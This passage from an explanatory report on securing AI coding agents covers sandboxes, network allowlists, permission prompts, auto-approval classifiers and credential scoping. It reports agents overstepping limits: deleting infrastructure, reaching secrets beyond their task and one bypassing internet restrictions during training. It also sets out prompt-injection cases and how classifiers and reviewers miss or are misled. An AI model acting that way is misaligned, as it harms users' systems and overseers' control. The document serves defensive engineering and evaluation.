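The supervisor has to avoid a well-known race in which a program asks to connect to an approved address, then changes the address in memory after the check but before the kernel reads it. Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so a later change has no effect.

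A harness can also give Sandlock a function to call at certain events. When the agent starts the test runner, the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The function recognises the test runner by name, which hostile code could disguise. Wang and Zheng therefore use the name only to decide when to tighten the limits, and rely on the kernel for containment.

Sandlock can also divide a job into stages with different limits. One stage may read a private file but have no network access, while the next has network access but receives only what the first passes on. This addresses prompt injection, which is dangerous when one process holds private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. The kernel enforces the separation but doesn't inspect the data passed between stages. The developer still has to find a division that suits the task.

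Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 5 ms longer to start in Sandlock than without a sandbox, and about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, which is within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle each network message, round-trip time rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters for a call to a language model that takes at least a tenth of a second.

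These figures support the claim of low overhead for starting commands and serving network requests, but they don't cover software builds, which can open thousands of files and are closer to an agent's usual work. Wang and Zheng also ran ten security checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders or use more memory than allowed, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten. The checks confirm that the rules take effect, but they are only weak evidence that the rules would withstand a determined attacker. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later and assumes that both the kernel and the harness that calls it can be trusted.

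### Why file limits need network limits

A sandbox that restricts only writing to files leaves secrets readable. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also lets sandboxed commands read most of the disk. A command with that access and an open network connection could send a private key to a stranger, who would still have it after the files were restored.

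Network limits alone aren't enough either. An agent that can write anywhere could regain network access by altering a program or settings file that something outside the sandbox later uses. Anthropic therefore considers both file and network limits necessary.

The usual network limit is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host name against the allowlist. The list starts empty. With manual approval, the command waits while the user decides whether to allow a new host. The network policy can therefore change while a command is running, even though Bubblewrap or Seatbelt has already fixed the file policy.

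Codex turns network access off by default. If users turn it on, commands get unrestricted access unless they also enable a separate proxy feature, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can download packages, after which the agent works offline by default. This has much the same effect as Sandlock withdrawing network access, but the point at which access ends is fixed in advance.

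An allowlist restricts where data can go, but Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic to check what the data contains. Anthropic warns that data can leak through a broad allowed domain such as github.com, where anyone can create a repository. The proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies, which hostile code may be able to falsify. Sandlock can apply narrower rules, such as letting a program read from one part of a website but not post to it. For encrypted traffic, the program must first accept a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt it.

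Network restrictions can also fail. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had bypassed one during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is more reliable because, as Anthropic notes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them. In the PocketOS incident, a sandbox that restricted only writes would have let the agent read the access token it found. A network allowlist without Railway's address would have stopped the deletion request if the agent had sent it from a sandboxed command. In the DataTalks.Club incident, an allowlist would have given little protection because Terraform needed to reach AWS for its legitimate work.

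### When a name refers to something else

Checks on files and programs often start from a name, which can refer to an unexpected file or program. In a case Commey cites, six coding assistants wrote to what looked like an ordinary project file but was a symbolic link, or pointer, to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed the link's name.

Commey's remedy is a macOS prototype called Zero-Trust Agent Cells, or ZTAC. The agent and its harness run in a sandbox that can't read the project's contents, use the network or start programs. They send each request to a broker, a program outside the sandbox. The broker finds the actual file, program or server named in the request and applies the policy to it. When the broker carries out the request, it checks that it is acting on what it approved. Any program the broker starts runs in another sandbox built from the same policy.

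Commey scripted 74 attacks, including re-creations of ten publicly disclosed incidents, and tested ordinary work separately.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Successful re-created incidents | Single operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 of 74 | 10 of 10 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| The same list with a command sandbox | 56 of 74 | 6 of 10 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
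| ZTAC | 2 of 74 | 0 of 10 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

In these tests, ZTAC therefore contained attacks much better than the command sandbox did. Part of the gap comes from the choice of attacks, since 21 of the 74 targeted the request protocol or approvals, or came from the agent process itself, and a command sandbox isn't designed to stop those. Without them, the command sandbox failed to stop 35 of 53 attacks, and ZTAC still failed to stop two. Both that got past ZTAC sent a disguised secret to a permitted server.

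The result comes from one researcher who wrote both the attacks and the defence. The command sandbox approximated those in commercial products, and ZTAC hasn't run with a real agent. ZTAC held 14 of the attacks for a person to approve or reject, so its success depends partly on that person. While building and reviewing the tests, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. He fixed them, but a prototype that had eight flaws probably has others.

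The improvement also had a considerable drawback. ZTAC doesn't let the programs it runs start other programs, which compilers and test tools do all the time. That rule made a build fail, one of the three failed workflows. The delay was a smaller drawback. An empty request took 4 ms, and a Python command that normally took 8 ms took 26 ms under ZTAC.

Ordinary sandboxes don't stop an agent from leaving a file in the project that the developer's editor or Git later runs outside any sandbox. All eight attacks of this type succeeded against the command sandbox. ZTAC blocked three and held five for review. Its rules cover only the kinds of file that Commey knew to be dangerous, so a tool that runs some other kind would need a new rule.

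### How the main harnesses differ

The comparison by Zhong and colleagues is a useful starting point but is already out of date. It lists Landlock as Codex's Linux sandbox, which matches the design described in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), but Codex now uses Bubblewrap with seccomp by default.

The table shows the current settings for five harnesses. The write and network columns apply when the sandbox is on.

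| Harness | Sandbox by default | Where commands can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Working folder and a temporary folder, except protected settings | No hosts until someone allows them |
| Codex | On | Workspace and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Off |
| Cursor | On | Workspace and temporary files | Off unless the user approves |
| Zed | On | Project folders, except `.git` | Off |
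| Kilo | Off | Explicitly allowed locations | Off |

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* presents the sandbox as an alternative to a very detailed command allowlist. Zed applies its limits to the terminal and to a tool for fetching web pages. Kilo's *Sandboxing* warns that a sandboxed agent can still read any file the user can read.

The earlier comparison lists an optional Docker sandbox for Gemini CLI, no sandbox for OpenCode, and an optional sandbox for Copilot in VS Code. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a sandboxing setting separate from the one that decides which terminal commands run without confirmation. GitHub also has a sandbox for Copilot's command-line version in public preview, and dsebastien's *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* describes it as available through an experimental option.

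Harnesses also respond differently when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, for example when a required package is missing, but an administrator can make it exit instead. Kilo refuses to run the affected tool, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Even an active sandbox may cover only part of the harness. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools, local tool servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points). Anthropic says that running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine isolates these too. However, the container or virtual machine protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

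Even in a writable project, Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings and certain Git files. Otherwise, a command could give the agent more permissions or add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. Zed doesn't let the agent ask for write access to `.git`, since the agent could add such hooks there.

### The objection that sandboxes get in the way

Critics argue that a sandbox can block legitimate work and still be too loose to protect the project. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors. When a command is blocked, the harness often offers to rerun it without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users may turn the sandbox off altogether.

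Anthropic's own list of incompatible tools supports the complaint. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect through its proxy. On macOS, some cloud tools fail to verify encrypted connections. A user can exclude such a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. Excluding `docker compose` is risky because it follows instructions in a project file the agent can edit.

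The option to retry a command outside the sandbox carries its own risk. In Claude Code, a rule that lets a command run without a prompt also lets it run outside the sandbox without one. A user who has allowed the download tool `curl` may therefore never see that a later download ran outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns off these retries, but commands the user has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

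Defenders reply that most commands need only slightly wider access. A build tool may need one more folder, and a package manager one more host. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node, make and the test tool pytest unmodified in Sandlock after granting access to temporary folders. They have not tested the many less common tools, where problems are more likely.

Some harnesses let users widen access in small steps. Zed's agent can request a temporary permission and must give a reason. A beta feature in Codex, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, lets users make a project writable while denying access to its password files. YoloFS, an experimental file system from Zhong and colleagues, lets users add access rules while the agent is working.

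A sandbox can also reduce interruptions, because commands that stay within its limits don't need individual approval. Anthropic's internal tests found 84% fewer permission prompts, a figure repeated by TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems in companies. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic and Cursor are describing their own products, and neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevents or how many users later turn it off.

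Sandboxes protect project files less well, because an agent that can edit source code can also ruin it. A perfect boundary around the project folder would not have helped in the 58% of reported cases where the harm stayed inside the folder. Making the project read-only would protect it, but the agent could then only give advice. Codex recommends write access in folders under version control, because a record of earlier versions is likely to exist there, and read-only access in all other folders.

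## Approving actions: human prompts and automated classifiers

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the command. Deleting a Git branch can be what the user asked for in one session and a serious mistake in another, even though the command and permissions are the same. An approval step adds this check before the action runs. At first, a person had to make each decision by answering a prompt. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began handing most of these decisions to a second model.

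### What a permission prompt asks of a person

A typical prompt shows a command for the user to approve or reject. To decide well, the user has to work out what the command will do on this computer, whether that falls within the request, and whether anyone could undo it. Often the user can't tell from the command alone, as Grigorev found with `terraform destroy`.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about these decisions. Participants weighed the scope and risk of the action, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent and the environment it was running in. They understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs and changed files, but an approval prompt appears before the action has produced any.

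Users judge commands less well as prompts repeat. Nearly every prompt concerns a harmless command, so users learn to answer "yes" without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Prompts also lead people to choose riskier settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost any action.

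Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

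People could be reading every prompt and still approve 97% of them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. The figure for plans is hard to compare, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design. A study would have to plant dangerous commands to find out whether people catch them.

### How many dangerous commands people stop

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

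The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone.

There are good reasons to discount the exact numbers. Anthropic makes the classifier and commissioned the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code and faced no consequences for wrong answers, so a developer guarding a live database may well do better. The fall over a session may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to get that far. The study also does not report how often safe actions were refused, so a reviewer that refused everything would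 have scored 100%. These weaknesses could narrow the gap of 75 percentage points, but their combined effect would have to be very large to close it.

Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those using the classifier. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ simply because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

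Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavier users hear about more problems and face more prompts, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings will solve approval fatigue.

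### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which an action classifier replaces most prompts. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans in August. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page, it is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Each tool call goes through the following steps until one of them settles it:

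1. **The user's rules.** Claude Code applies the user's rules for allowing, blocking or asking about particular actions. It first sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command, because the classifier would never see those commands.
2. **Reading and project edits.** Claude Code allows actions that only read, along with file edits inside the working folder, apart from some protected files. Anthropic lets these edits skip the classifier to avoid slowing routine coding, and because users can review them through version control.
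3. **A fast filter.** Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The first pass gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. **A slower review.** If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. **After a denial.** The action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

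An unattended run has no user to ask, so Anthropic originally ended the run when it reached the limit. In the current version, the agent still can't take the blocked action, but it keeps working. This prevents false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also removes a point at which a badly behaving agent would have had to stop.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server. The default rules block `terraform destroy` and searching credential stores for usable tokens, so they address central steps in the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents. But a user can lift many blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and Grigorev had agreed to the agent's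 proposal.

In the original design, the classifier saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. Restoring both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

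Anthropic has since given the classifier the project's file of standing instructions as well. Before commands that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier also gets a report from Git on whether there is any. A separate check scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

Withholding information from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. *Intent Contracts* (2026) instead proposes a planning model that has no tools and declares what it intends to do. The trusted part of the system then checks the declaration before anything runs.

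### Error rates and the effect of rare dangers

Anthropic published three sets of results in March. They show what the second pass gains and what it loses.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

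The 17% is nine misses out of 52 actions, a sample small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history on the server.

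How useful these error rates are depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 1 action in 1,000 reaching the classifier is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous and 99,900 are harmless:

correct blocks = 100 × 0.83 = 83

misses = 100 × 0.17 = 17

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400

Only 83 of the classifier's 483 blocks, or 17%, are correct. It wrongly blocks just one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions are so common that these errors make up most of its blocks. The share of correct blocks changes quickly with the assumed rate of dangerous actions.

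| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the fast filter alone would miss about seven dangerous actions and raise nearly 8,500 false alarms. The second pass would remove about 8,100 of those false alarms but let about ten more dangerous actions through.

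If every block went to a person, they would answer almost five unnecessary questions for each useful one and soon tire of them. Auto mode returns the block to the agent instead, so after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try once more. Misses matter more, because the harmful actions run. On these figures, the classifier reduces p, the chance that an action does harm, to about a sixth of its previous value.

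### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex sends far fewer actions to the reviewer because the agent works inside Codex's usual sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

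In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution or the theft or upload of data. OpenAI also found that it approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. If users approve dangerous commands out of habit, this agreement is weak evidence that the reviewer's decisions are sound.

Auto-review can't catch harm that stays inside the sandbox, such as the loss of uncommitted work in a project. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in their testing where someone could mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

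### What outside tests found

Measured error rates vary widely with the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode, soon after its release, on 128 requests for infrastructure work that deliberately left the target, the blast radius or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions the user had not authorised (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

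This was partly because 37% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of the actions it saw, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't consider the two figures contradictory. Their result fits Anthropic's explanation of the misses, since consent is hardest to judge when the request is vague.

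Anthropic's August announcement includes two other outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

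The zero result is weak evidence for the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with the checks bypassed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate without review was 19.03%, so Auto-review appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Testing a fixed set of scenarios also can't rule out successful attacks in others. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later succeeded against auto mode in small samples.

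All these reviewers judge an action before it happens. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that shows the action's effects before the reviewer decides. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

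The study used two benchmarks. One has 682 tasks in which carrying out a request carelessly causes harm. The other has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking project tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file.

| Approval system | Tasks ending in harm, first benchmark | Tasks ending in harm, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |

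The second benchmark also pairs each dangerous task with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. In the researchers' own harness, Caper's reviewer blocked 62% of the twins when it lacked the record of effects and 1% when it had the record. Even a stricter reviewer could not have told the twins from the dangerous tasks by reading only the request and command.

The researchers tested their own system and ran each task once. They used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and auto mode's classifier, so the auto mode figures are better evidence about its design than about Anthropic's product. Caper can report an attempt to act outside the container, such as deleting a cloud volume, but can't safely run the action to see its effects.

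### Fixed limits, a second model or fewer questions

When auto mode appeared, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a model may not give the same answer every time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. In August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier was better than constant prompts, but noted that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He asked for more independent evidence on prompt injection and preferred to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

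The way auto mode handles limits stated in conversation supports his argument. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier will block pushes, but it rereads the conversation each time to find that instruction, which can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic tells users who want a "hard guarantee" to write a deny rule. The default policy can also change between versions. At launch it blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch, but it now allows them.

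Fixed limits work poorly for actions that are appropriate only in some cases. In an example from Anthropic, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier detected the mismatch. A fixed ban on granting roles would also have blocked the legitimate request. A narrower rule could have allowed only the billing role, but someone would have had to anticipate the task.

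The classifier and the agent are also both Claude models by default, so they may tend to make the same mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanation from the classifier doesn't prevent this.

Another proposal keeps people in charge of a few large decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that human involvement is often most valuable at decision boundaries and when something unusual happens, though the evidence doesn't establish where the threshold should lie. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose "approve" setting works this way. Agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking but need confirmation before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands.

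The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this idea some support, since it suggests that people engage with larger questions. It doesn't show that they catch the dangerous plans, and a plan can't list commands the agent hasn't chosen yet. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected agents' work but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

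Having people write rules in advance has not worked well either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote stopped less overreach than individual approval prompts or automated review.

A team can combine these methods. For example, Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode can run together. Given the measured miss rates, a fixed limit is the better protection against irreversible damage wherever the task permits one. A classifier is better suited to actions that depend on what the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. Reviewers need to see the consequences of an action before it runs, such as the full list of what `terraform destroy` will delete.

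## Credentials and repository permissions

Sandboxes and approval checks apply on the computer where the agent runs, but a credential, such as a password, access token or cryptographic key, lets the agent act on other computers. Those computers generally accept requests from anyone who presents a valid credential. A team therefore has to decide which credentials an agent can use and which changes the shared repository will accept from it.

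### How an agent reaches beyond its own machine

Programs often receive credentials through environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes to the programs it starts. If the agent's environment variables include a developer's cloud key, every shell command the agent runs gets a copy.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested a small agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in four scenarios, ten times each without protection. In the environment-variable scenario, the agent went beyond its task to reach secrets in all ten runs. In another, it used the shell in four of ten runs although its file tools were enough. Goel designed the scenarios to expose these risks, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work, but given these results it is hard to argue that an agent will leave a key alone because its task doesn't require it.

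The agent can also gain permissions through a build system, a service that compiles, tests and often deploys a project whenever someone pushes code. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, each automated job sequence is called a workflow. Workflows often hold keys for publishing packages or changing live servers. If an agent in a tight sandbox edits a test script and pushes it, the build system runs the script on another machine, where the workflow's keys are accessible. Goel calls this privilege amplification. It requires no software flaw, because the build system is working as intended. Workflow logs can also leak credentials if a failed step prints a token and the agent reads the log to diagnose the failure.

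A 2022 study by Koishybayev and others, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. An agent running inside such a workflow may be able to use those extra privileges. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in a workflow shares one trust domain by default, so a misbehaving agent could read authentication secrets and contact any server.

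### The developer's credentials or an identity of its own

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the developer's credentials. Parkinson and colleagues examine this arrangement for an assistant connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. With an older type of GitHub token that carries the broad "repo" permission, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the developer can access. It needs only two read-only tools, limited to one repository, to summarise that repository's open issues.

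In 2025, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner described an attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token restricted to reading that public repository would have prevented the leak.

When an agent uses a developer's identity, the server also can't apply stricter rules to the agent than to the developer, and the agent could approve a colleague's pull request in the developer's name. If the agent's token leaks, revoking it may interrupt the developer's own tools.

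A separate identity solves these problems but can create a new confused deputy. In one of Goel's scenarios, a company gives its agent broad access to source code and internal services, then lets all its developers use the agent. A developer who can't open a repository can then ask the agent to fetch a file from it. One remedy is an on-behalf-of token, which passes on the user's authority without exceeding it.

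| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's credentials | Everything those credentials open | The server can't distinguish the agent from the person |
| Agent's own identity | Whatever the team grants it | Users may reach things through the agent that they can't reach themselves |
| On-behalf-of token | At most what the user can reach | The team has more tokens to manage, and narrow ones can interrupt work |

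GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent, runs on GitHub's servers. It responds only to people with write access to the repository and can't reach any other repository, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

### Scoped, short-lived tokens and proxies

An issuer, such as GitHub, a cloud provider or a company's own identity service, creates an access token after checking who is requesting it. The token contains, or points to a record of, the identity it represents, the resources it covers, the operations it permits and its expiry time. The server checks these details on each request but usually doesn't check who is holding the token, so someone who steals it can use it.

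GitHub's fine-grained tokens can grant read-only access to a single repository. A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own identity, can obtain tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. GitHub revokes its own coding agent's token at the end of each session and doesn't automatically pass build-system secrets to the agent.

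A short lifetime helps when someone finds a token in an old log, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing the token immediately. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-hour token with the same permissions would have allowed it, while a token whose scope was limited to web domains would have prevented it.

Permissions can also outlast their purpose within a session. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must copy a timeout setting from one source file to another. The agent needs the second file for only part of the job, but a fixed list of permitted files would leave it accessible for the whole run. The paper's PORTICO system grants access when the agent reaches the step that needs the file and withdraws it when the step ends. The agent can request access that the task's rules already provide for, but it can't create new permissions.

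A team can go further and never give the agent the token. The agent sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox without a token. The proxy checks the request against its rules, adds the token, forwards the request and returns the response to the agent.

This keeps the key from leaking, but the agent can still misuse it through the proxy. A proxy that forwards every request to a cloud provider will forward a request to delete a database, so the proxy has to check the operation as well as the destination. GitHub applies a narrow version of this idea to Copilot's cloud agent, which can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly and can only perform simple push operations. This gives the agent far fewer ways to misuse its access than a general Git credential would.

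### The repository gate, step by step

An agent can contribute to a shared repository without controlling the main code. Copilot's cloud agent is a useful example because GitHub enforces most of the steps itself.

1. **The agent writes to a separate branch.** GitHub normally creates a branch whose name begins with `copilot/` and lets the agent push only there. If someone calls the agent into an existing pull request, it can write to that pull request's branch instead.
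2. **The changes go into a pull request.** In GitHub's documentation of April 2026, the agent creates a draft but can't mark it as ready for review, approve it or merge it. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes a version in which the user also decides whether to create the pull request at all.
3. **Automated tests run without production secrets.** By default, workflows don't start when Copilot pushes. A person with write access first has to approve the run, and GitHub's *configuring agent settings* warns that person to look closely at changes to workflow files. Approval doesn't remove any secrets, so the team should put ordinary tests in a workflow that has none.
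4. **Someone else approves the changes.** Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work. Otherwise, one developer could direct the agent, approve the result and add code that nobody else had seen.
5. **The protected branch refuses other routes.** A branch protection rule can make the server reject direct pushes to the main branch. It can also reject forced pushes, which replace a branch's history instead of adding to it.

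A branch rule enforced by the server is much stronger than a filter on shell commands. The server examines the requested change to the branch, so rewording the command or hiding it in a script makes no difference. But an identity with administrator rights could change the rule, which is a good reason never to give those rights to an agent.

A mistake that stays on the agent's branch is easy to undo, since the team can close the pull request and delete the branch. In the expected-loss formula, r is close to 1 for such mistakes. But the gate can't undo a leak. In a public repository, anyone can read a branch as soon as the agent pushes it, so a password in a commit is exposed before the review begins. The gate also doesn't protect databases, cloud accounts or uncommitted files on a developer's computer.

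### Letting the agent propose and another job write

In the arrangement above, the agent can still write to one branch. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, removes even that permission by default. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as a process running in an untrusted context with read-only permissions.

In GitHub's design, the agent's job can read the code and other material but can't change anything on GitHub. When the agent wants to open an issue, add a comment or propose a code change, it produces a structured request. The workflow then removes secrets from the output and checks it for threats. Separate jobs with write permission carry out the requests that the configuration allows, but only after the agent has finished. In GitHub's sample configuration, the agent can read code and workflow runs and can request only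 a new issue or a comment.

This separation limits what prompt injection can do, because the model it affects has no write permission. A hijacked agent can request only the kinds of change that someone has listed in advance, and the job that writes the changes can cap the number of each kind. GitHub says the separation adds one job to each run.

The writing job is a deputy with authority that the agent lacks, and it can do harm by carrying out a request that looks correct. For example, a comment containing a paragraph of confidential source code can be formatted as correctly as one containing a bug summary. GitHub's threat check is meant to catch such cases, but it has to evaluate content, which is harder than enforcing a permission.

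The separation also doesn't guarantee that a person reviews the result. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* states that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically. Teams can also give custom jobs direct write access, which GitHub treats as a separate trust boundary. A team that wants human review has to require it in the repository's rules.

### Files that need stricter rules

A faulty line in ordinary source code usually does nothing until someone merges it and runs the program. Changes to some other files take effect sooner, with more authority, or over many later sessions. Reviewers see little sign of this difference in the diff, which lists the changed lines.

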